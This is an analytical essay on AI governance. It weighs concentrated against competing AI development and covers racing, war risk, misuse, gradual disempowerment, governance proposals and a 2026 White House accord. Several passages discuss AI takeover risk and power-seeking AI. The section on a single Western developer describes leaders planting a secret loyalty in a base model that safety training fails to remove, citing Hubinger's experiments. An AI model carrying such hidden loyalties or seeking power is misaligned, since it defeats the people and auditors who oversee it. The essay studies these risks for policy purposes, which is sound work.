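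## Are many competing AI powers more dangerous than one?

Some people who fear dictatorship would still choose one dominant AI power over many competing ones. They expect rivals to neglect safety to stay ahead, and they think rivals might go to war or make the means of mass killing available to anyone. Competition might also push people out of the economy and government without anyone intending it.

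### How competition can weaken safety work

A company that spends three months testing a model is set back by the delay, while everyone benefits from a safer model. If its nearest rival is only two months behind, the company also loses its lead. Each company may therefore test less than it would like, even if all of them would prefer a rule that made everyone test for longer.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. The change came in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. An executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened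 or dropped promises to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to expert reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

A company can blame its rivals for something it wanted to do anyway, so the executive's explanation doesn't prove that competition caused the change. Competition can also spread good practice. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023 and 11 other companies then adopted similar ones. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse. Companies seem to have copied one another's safety policies while these were easy to follow, and retreated from them once a pause became a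 real possibility.

### How rivalry could lead to war

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country racing to superintelligence runs three risks: a rival could overtake it, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI. They argue from theory and history and do not survey experts.

War could start in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that was losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and expect to win. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer systems. States have also attacked rivals they feared would become too powerful, and an intelligence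 explosion could create that fear very quickly.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even against a superintelligence. China doesn't yet appear to be racing, though American talk of a race might prompt it to start.

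Much of the danger of war comes from the prospect that one side will win. If no country could gain a decisive lead, governments would have much less reason to strike first. The paper therefore does little to support a national bid for dominance, and it warns that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. A single world authority would end the rivalry, but only after the other powers had agreed to join it or been defeated.

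### How wide access could enable mass killing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In his version, anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Science students would eventually have worked out how to do it, and governments could not have confiscated every piece of glass. Extortionists, nihilists or the merely curious would probably have destroyed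 many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

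The number of people with access matters because only a tiny fraction of them need to be murderous. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 63%. With a thousand people, it would be about 0.1%.

Advanced AI could let more people build weapons if it did the expert design work for anyone who asked. Competition makes this more likely, because companies win customers by selling better products sooner and more cheaply, and one careless company could be enough. But competing companies could all block dangerous requests, and even a monopoly could sell an unsafe model to everyone. Bostrom's argument is therefore a stronger objection to giving the public unrestricted access to AI than to having several AI projects.

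Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that a general ability to prevent such disasters would require much stronger policing and global governance. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he calls this "a considerable reason" in favour of comprehensive surveillance and global governance, and says the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He adds that other considerations, which his paper leaves out, could outweigh it.

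### How people could lose influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition could disempower humanity even if no person or AI system tried to seize power. Competition pushes firms to replace managers as well as other employees with AI, because a firm that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers can act faster and more cheaply than one whose managers check every decision. As people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, employers have even more reason to use AI.

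Wages make up about 60% of US output, and household spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and, with it, much of their influence over what the economy produces. In the milder version, people are rich but have little say in the economy's direction. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

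Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar point about competing misaligned systems. Chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. A balance of power among AI systems could likewise leave people with none.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit's paper, objects that people would still own land and companies after their wages disappeared, and could tax whatever AI systems earned. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would also have superintelligent advisers to warn them if competition was about to ruin them. If the advisers were truthful, these leaders could probably agree to stop. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe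 caused by misalignment. One reader replied that humans could lose power this way without misalignment in the ordinary sense, even if AI systems did what their developers wanted.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit's account for including only feedback that speeds up the decline. Jedlička argues that people who saw the decline coming would organise against it, and expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

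The objection about ownership makes total disempowerment less likely, but most people own little capital. If only owners kept their influence, competition would lead to another form of concentrated power. A single dominant actor would be under less pressure to replace people with AI and could choose to keep them involved, but it would not need their labour any more than competing firms would.

### One Western project or several?

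Hadshar and Davidson weighed several of these dangers in their note for Forethought. China would remain a competitor whether the West had one project or several.

| | Effect of merging the Western projects | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Less, but perhaps not much less | Whether regulation could slow several companies |
| Racing with China | Unclear | How much China would speed up in response |
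| Concentration of power | Greater | How well rules could limit the single project |
| Security against theft | Unclear | Whether better defences would outweigh stronger attacks |

A merger would lengthen America's lead over China only if the gain from pooling chips outweighed the effects of bureaucracy and lost innovation, and if China didn't speed up just as much in response.

Hadshar and Davidson found the overall effect of centralising AGI development very unclear, but they tentatively opposed it because it would concentrate power. They doubted it would greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover or greatly improve America's chance of reaching AGI first. They also thought how well either arrangement was run mattered more than the number of projects.

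Hadshar and Davidson listed several ways they could be wrong. It might be possible to protect one project from thieves but not several, or regulation might fail to slow a race between companies. China might lack the chips to respond to a merger, in which case America's lead would grow. AI takeover and the spread of world-ending technology might also matter more than concentrated power. They doubted this but hadn't modelled it. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they said was lower than many people's estimates.

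Commenters objected mainly to that estimate. One argued that the conclusion depends entirely on it, because rule by whoever controls the AI is a danger only if people can control it. Another compared each additional AGI project to another draw from Bostrom's urn. A third thought centralisation would greatly slow progress, leaving more time for safety work. In the discussion that followed, one person blamed the slow progress of nuclear fusion on concentrating funding on one type of reactor, while another thought fusion was simply hard.

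### A comparison with invented figures

An example with invented figures shows how the choice depends on these judgements. Suppose that AI takeover, catastrophic war or catastrophic misuse would destroy all the value of the future, and that dictatorship would destroy a share v of it. The share v is 0 if dictatorship destroys none of that value and 1 if it is as bad as extinction.

| | One actor | Many actors |
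|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 15% |
| Catastrophic war or misuse | 0% | 5% |
| Dictatorship | 30% | 10% |
| Expected share of value lost | 0.10 + 0.30v | 0.20 + 0.10v |

The two arrangements are equally bad when 0.10 + 0.30v = 0.20 + 0.10v, which gives v = 0.5. Each then loses a quarter of the future's value on average. One actor is better only if v is below 0.5. In general, the break-even v is the extra chance of total loss with many actors divided by the extra chance of dictatorship with one.

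To test the commenters' objection, suppose that competition always makes takeover one and a half times as likely. If there is no takeover, the chances of war and dictatorship stay the same as in the first example.

| Takeover risk with one actor | Takeover risk with many | Break-even v |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.77 |
| 40% | 60% | None (one actor is always better) |

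The commenters are right that the answer can change with the risk of takeover. If that risk is above about 28% with a single actor, a single actor is better even if dictatorship is as bad as extinction. But the answer changes only because competition raises the risk. If takeover were equally likely in both worlds, the break-even v would be about 0.27 whether the risk was 2% or 40%. So Hadshar and Davidson's doubt that merging would greatly reduce the risk matters as much to their verdict as their low estimate of it.

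People dispute every figure in this comparison. The effect of competition on takeover depends partly on whether rival systems would share flaws and whether sound systems could contain a rogue one. War and misuse would destroy less of the future's value than the table assumes if humanity could recover. If they destroyed only half of it, the break-even v would fall to about 0.38. The chance of dictatorship with one actor depends on how well its internal rules hold and on whether someone steals its model, which could create a rival. The November estimate of a 23% chance of rule by fewer than 25 people doesn't show how much the number of projects matters.

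The choice of v is partly a moral judgement. Someone who expects a very rich dictator to let most people live well will choose a low v. Someone who thinks that only a narrow range of values leads to a very good future may choose a v close to 1, even for a fairly kind dictator. If permanent tyranny is worse than extinction, v is greater than 1.

Most public arguments about existential risk from AI seem to be about probabilities. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its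 failures. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage, in which case the 30% chance of dictatorship with one actor would hardly matter.

### What experts expect

The best recent evidence about expert opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. About four-fifths of the experts completed all three.

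Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

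| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts considered centralisation and competition about equally dangerous if no new measures were taken. The gap between 18.0% and 16.6% is far smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either figure. They expected practical measures to reduce the risk from competition more than the risk from centralisation. They may have thought it easier to regulate a race than to break up concentrated power, but Saeri and colleagues couldn't establish the reason. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from all the risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% included power centralisation.

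These figures can't replace the invented ones in the comparison. The experts judged risks in the world as they expected it to develop, and nobody asked them to compare one AI project with several. The power centralisation category also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a $100 billion loss is far less severe than a permanent dictatorship. Competition can cause some of the other harms in the table, such as the release of unsafe systems, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice.

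The experts may also be too pessimistic. They specialise in AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters, and some volunteered for the study, which could have attracted people who were already worried. On the other hand, they answered before the rapid AI progress of 2026.

Rendall and colleagues cite a larger 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 40% gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That share is high, but an AI system can seek power without managing to take over, so the result is little help in choosing between the rows of the takeover table.

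### What happens if somebody wins?

A world with many AI powers may not stay that way. Training costs could become so high that only one project can afford them, or the leader could use AI research to pull far ahead. Governments might also merge the projects for security reasons. Some people conclude that centralisation is inevitable, so it would be better to plan a good version now.

Forethought was not convinced, because rising costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily a single one. If developing AGI cost each company $100 billion and brought in $250 billion in total, two equal competitors would each make a $25 billion profit, but three would each lose money. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and governments can work closely with several companies without merging them.

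Disasters could still push a competitive world towards concentration. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* imagines a future in which researchers remove the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download, and hackers use it to attack companies and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the publication of large models, and businesses have to buy protection from the companies that sell closed ones. In another of its imagined futures, a crisis over AI-generated fakes leads the United States to restrict open models, and a few firms come to dominate the market. These are stories rather than forecasts, but fear of misuse could plausibly increase the power of large AI companies in this way.

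This possibility weakens the case for competition. Suppose that half of all races end with one winner and that 30% of winners become dictators. Even if dictatorship never happens in the other half, the overall chance of dictatorship is 15% instead of 10%, and the break-even v rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If every race ended with one winner, dictatorship would be as likely as with a single actor from the start. Competition would then raise the risk of takeover and war without reducing the risk of dictatorship.

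The winner might also be worse than a project governments had planned together. Rendall and colleagues point out that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so the least cautious competitor may finish first. It would then have unchecked power and an AI system that nobody had properly tested.

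## Can a society avoid both concentrated control and uncontrolled spread?

Some people hope for a safe route between an AI dictatorship and a free-for-all among AI powers. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a similar balance in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), which argues that people are free only where the state is strong enough to protect them from one another and society is strong enough to restrain the state.

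### From states to AI

The Tiv people of Nigeria had no central state before British rule. They stopped anyone from becoming a ruler, partly by accusing people who grew too powerful of witchcraft, but this also kept them from building institutions that could enforce laws. Imperial China had the opposite problem, a capable state that its subjects couldn't control. Athens strengthened both its government and its citizens' power over it. Citizens could banish a politician for ten years if at least 6,000 of them voted.

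Acemoglu and Robinson thought such a balance had to be maintained continually. As officials find new ways to tax and police people, citizens have to find new ways to organise. They called this contest the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Harris (2025) described a similar choice for AI in *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk. Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about the harms of technology. Under the option he called "Let It Rip", developers publish their models, governments deregulate, and every business and sixteen-year-old gets the latest AI. He expected this to lead to chaos, with floods of fakes, more hacking and new biological dangers. Under "Lock It Down", a few trusted companies or states keep the technology to themselves, which he expected to lead to dystopia. He asked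 his audience which state, company or chief executive they would trust with a million times more power than anyone else.

Harris wanted power to come with matching responsibility at every level. His proposed first steps included product liability for AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and a campaign against pervasive surveillance. These steps are modest compared with the dangers he described, and they do not settle who should hold the most capable models. He pointed out that countries had cooperated to limit nuclear tests and protect the ozone layer, but conceded that AI is a much harder case.

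In his essay series *AI and Leviathan*, the economist Sam Hammond applied Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor to AI, arguing that widely available AI could outrun the state's ability to enforce its laws. A state that adopted AI to keep up might end up watching everyone. In *The Narrow Path* (2025), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode, he and the hosts discussed whether nineteenth-century government structures could adapt in time or whether a faster private sector would replace them. If companies took over the work of government, a failure to control AI's spread would itself have concentrated power.

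### Why a cure for one danger can worsen the other

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes a trade-off between control and distribution. Governments can reduce misuse by limiting access to the best models, keeping AI research secret or restricting open models, but each measure leaves fewer people with advanced AI. Wide access and transparency make a power grab harder, but they also help terrorists and criminals.

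Barak calls privacy one of the strongest defences against totalitarianism, yet an AI company that keeps no record of what its customers do may never learn that one of them is designing a virus. He suggests that only AI monitors should see the data, under clear rules about what they may report. This would protect customers from curious employees, but it would do less against a government that could rewrite the rules so that the monitors report its critics.

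In *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak warns that governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedom. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the US surveillance that Snowden exposed was partly aimed at real terrorists, but he thinks the loss of liberty wasn't worth it in either case. These precedents are less reassuring if AI lets one small group kill millions of people, because a society can allow much more privacy when it can survive occasionally failing to catch a terrorist.

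### Selling every model and obeying the law

Cotra proposes two rules to stop a leading AI company from gaining unaccountable power. The company would have to sell access to any model it used internally and train its models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for the chief executive to secretly train a model to do something else, and a third party would verify compliance with both rules.

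The sales rule would formally end exclusive access to the strongest AI. But a company that sold access while keeping 90% of its computing power for itself could still run nine times as many copies as all its customers combined. And if the law allowed three months for safety testing before release and capability doubled every month, customers would always be using models an eighth as capable as the company's newest.

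More people would also get dangerous capabilities, but this would be easier to reverse than publishing the weights, because the company could still monitor its customers and cut them off. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer deciding whether to use an American model. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, he may as well try, but if the company might detect him and expose his plan, he has a strong reason not to.

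A company could also comply by not using the model at all. A model too dangerous to sell would then be off limits for the company's own research, which might slow an intelligence explosion. Barak similarly argues that training a successor and working for the military are among the riskiest uses of AI, so a developer whose safeguards are good enough for those should be able to make a model safe to sell. But a model that is safe with a hundred vetted researchers could still be dangerous with a million strangers, if a few of them want to cause a pandemic.

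Training models to obey the law helps against both dangers, because such a model should refuse to help either a terrorist or a chief executive planning a coup. It offers less protection from a government that controls the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, and an AI that obeyed German law as officials interpreted it would have served him. To guard against such a government, the model would need to respect constitutional limits that a temporary majority can't suspend, and someone would have to decide what those limits meant.

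### One developer and many sellers

Another proposal would have a single Western project train the base models and test them for catastrophic risks. Only this project would be allowed to increase the computing power used in training, so Western companies would not race to build bigger models. The project could not sell to the public itself. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products and compete to sell them.

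This arrangement would do a lot to prevent a commercial monopoly, but less to prevent a coup. The project would need AI research agents for its own work, so its leaders would have the most capable systems before the sellers did. They could also put a secret loyalty into the base model. In Hubinger's experiments, further safety training often failed to remove hidden behaviour, so the loyalty might survive in every company's version. An alignment flaw in the base model could spread in the same way. The arrangement would be much safer if the sellers could inspect the base model and its training, and could refuse to use it.

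### A temporary coalition of democracies

MacAskill's note for Forethought describes how a coalition of democracies might share control of an AGI project. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country might use advanced technology to multiply its citizens, perhaps including digital ones, and take over. If every country had one vote, around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

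The coalition's agreement would expire after some years, and its members would then negotiate a new one. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent. The United States had about 61% of the votes under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, but accepted a limit of 40% in the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. A dominant country can therefore give up control on roughly the promised schedule. But a superintelligence might enable the United States to ignore its partners, which satellites didn't.

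A coalition running a single project would reduce the risk of rule by one leader and leave thieves and terrorists with fewer places to get advanced AI. However, it would concentrate AI in the hope of sharing power later. Barak doubts that this works, and compares it to bloody revolutions, which often lead to authoritarian regimes. MacAskill argues only that the possibility of an AGI project becoming a world government makes a coalition more desirable, and leaves open whether a coalition is best overall.

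### Shares for anyone who can buy them

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that AGI be developed by one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. The host government would set safety rules but promise not to nationalise the companies. The companies could spread their data centres across several countries to make seizure harder. Rival states would have some reason to invest in the project instead of racing against it or sabotaging it, though Bostrom thinks China might well continue with its own project.

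He compares this with nationalisation using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. A nationalised American project would have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

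This comparison is a poor guide to control if some shares carry more votes than others. In one version of Bostrom's plan, each ordinary share has one vote and each share in a special class, which could include founders' shares, has 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the special class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes (10 / 10.99). Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely distributed, but the plan's effect on concentration depends heavily on how many votes each class of share carries.

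The plan would also make it harder for a president to seize a company, which would weaken the state's last resort against a company that tried to seize power. Regulators would still be responsible for dealing with misuse. Bostrom thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow in a fast takeoff, so officials might have to work inside the company, which would bring the company and the state closer together. The plan's main attraction is that it resembles how the industry already works. Anthropic, for example, was private when Bostrom wrote the paper and now sells its shares on the stock market.

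### Making defence easier

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023. He wanted people to speed up the development of technologies, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, that protect people without giving anyone power over others. He noted that mountains had helped Switzerland remain decentralised. If defence is easy, people are harder to conquer and have less need for a powerful ruler to protect them.

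Barak supports a similar programme of early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. He doesn't expect companies to be able to withhold dangerous biological advice forever, because open models keep improving. He thinks the companies' restrictions can delay access to that advice, and that governments should use the time to build physical defences.

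This approach seems to avoid the trade-off better than most, but it may be too slow, because a new model can spread in a day and a vaccine factory takes years to build. Some defences would also help tyrants, since secure software would protect a dictator's drones as well as a hospital's records. In January 2025, Buterin added an emergency measure to his proposal. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week, so that the world could cut its computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The approval would apply to all the chips or none, to prevent the bodies from favouring one country, but whoever controlled it would still have a great deal of power.

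### Not building superintelligence

Halting work on the most powerful AI would remove what makes both a race and a monopoly so dangerous. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes a ban on superintelligence and on AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. Developers could still build "tool AI", which lacks at least one of those three traits or keeps people closely involved in its decisions. The essay accepts that some cures would arrive later, but argues that humanity can wait until it knows how to build stronger systems safely.

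The essay favours strict limits on publishing the most powerful AI tools because they can be misused. It argues that open models probably wouldn't do much to spread power, since free operating systems haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. Its alternatives include publicly owned AI, a fund that would pay citizens dividends from AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to serve their users.

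A halt to AI development would be hard to enforce. Barak points out that developers might disguise training as ordinary use of a model, and that inspections intrusive enough to catch them could also concentrate power. A halt might also protect the companies already in the lead, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the first five nuclear powers. If companies paused only the training of new models, they might compete harder to sell their existing ones.

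Cheating on a pause would be most rewarding when everyone else complied. If capability doubled every three months, a project that secretly continued for a year would become 16 times as capable as equally advanced rivals that had stopped. A pause therefore helps prevent concentration only if inspectors can detect violations within months. Barak still thinks a verified pause should be an option. He was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, included complete transparency about research and wide access to AI, because people often assume that a pause requires central control.

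### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should assess them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the results.

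The companies later agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date too, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

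The accord does more about accidents and misuse than about concentrated power. Better monitoring could reveal that a model helps with biological weapons or breaks into computer systems. But none of the four layers limits what a company's leaders may do with their own models or requires them to share the strongest ones. An auditor checking a model's alignment might find a secret loyalty if the company allowed a thorough enough search.

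The auditor's independence is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then approve them. Desai's firm sells AI audits and might benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound, because an auditor chosen and paid by the company is a weak check on the person who runs it.

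Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The text allows for later laws. Without such laws, a company that breaks its word has violated no legal duty that a court could enforce, and developers outside the six companies in the accord have promised nothing.

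The administration's next proposals may come from its AI task force. Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), which gives it until around the start of February. Intelligence officials are well placed to discover theft or a plot inside a company. But they answer to the president, and in nonplus's estimates of the risk of rule by a few people, most of the danger comes from heads of government.

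The government's other measures also reflect the trade-off Barak describes. Its order limiting access to Anthropic's most advanced models reduced the number of people who could misuse them, but also the number who could benefit from them or use them to check the government's power. Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), so the international race continues even if the six American companies behave well.

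### How wide is the passage?

A simple model with invented figures shows what the width depends on. Suppose that n independent actors hold advanced AI, that the chance of one of them becoming a dictator is 30% divided by n, and that each has a chance m of causing a catastrophe by misuse or accident. If the two dangers don't overlap, the total risk is 0.30/n + 1 − (1 − m)^n. Suppose also that people will accept a total risk of up to 20%.

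| Chance that each actor causes a catastrophe (m) | Numbers of actors that keep the risk below 20% | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 to 20 | 11% |
| 2% | 2 to 9 | 15% |
| 3% | 3 or 4 | 19% |
| 5% | None | 24% |

If each actor is dangerous enough, no number of actors is acceptable. Better defences would help by reducing m, and stronger checks inside each project would help by reducing the 30%. If those checks cut it to 10%, one, two or three actors would be acceptable even with m at 5%. How well people run AI projects can therefore matter more than how many projects there are, as Hadshar and Davidson also thought.

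The range of acceptable numbers of actors can also shrink until it excludes a world that was inside it. With eight actors and m at 1%, the total risk is about 11%. If more capable models raised m to 3%, the risk would be about 25%. At least four of the eight would have to give up their AI to bring it below 20%, and they would probably resist. Adding actors is much easier than removing them, so a government that expects m to rise has a reason to start with fewer.

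Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor stays open because citizens can respond to a stronger state, for example by striking or refusing to pay taxes. AI could weaken those responses by replacing people's labour. It could also strengthen the state within months, while a new political movement or law may take years. The balance might survive if courts, newspapers and citizens had strong AI too, but it would then depend on their continued access, which the state or a company might be able to cut off.

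### When both dangers arrive together

Harris drew centralisation and decentralisation as two separate axes, so a world could be far along both, even though the image of a passage suggests that moving away from one wall always brings you closer to the other. In some ways this has already happened, since anyone can download capable open models while a few companies keep much stronger ones to themselves. Such a world could suffer both attacks by many small groups and a power grab by a single large one.

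In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "Paper Leviathan" for states that repress their people but are too weak to protect them or provide decent services, as Argentina and Colombia have been at times. An AI regime could likewise be strong enough to silence its critics but still fail to stop an engineered virus.

Barak thinks that if AGI goes badly, the most likely cause is a combination of problems, which he calls a "hot mess". In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, and data centre construction slows. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and bars the public from all new models, so only the companies' researchers and the national security agencies can use the best AI. China begins its own secret programme,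 and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

In this story, wide access leads to an attack, which leads to concentrated control and then a war between rivals. A government could make the concentration less dangerous by deciding beforehand what an emergency restriction would cover, when it would expire, and which courts and outside inspectors would keep their access to the restricted models.
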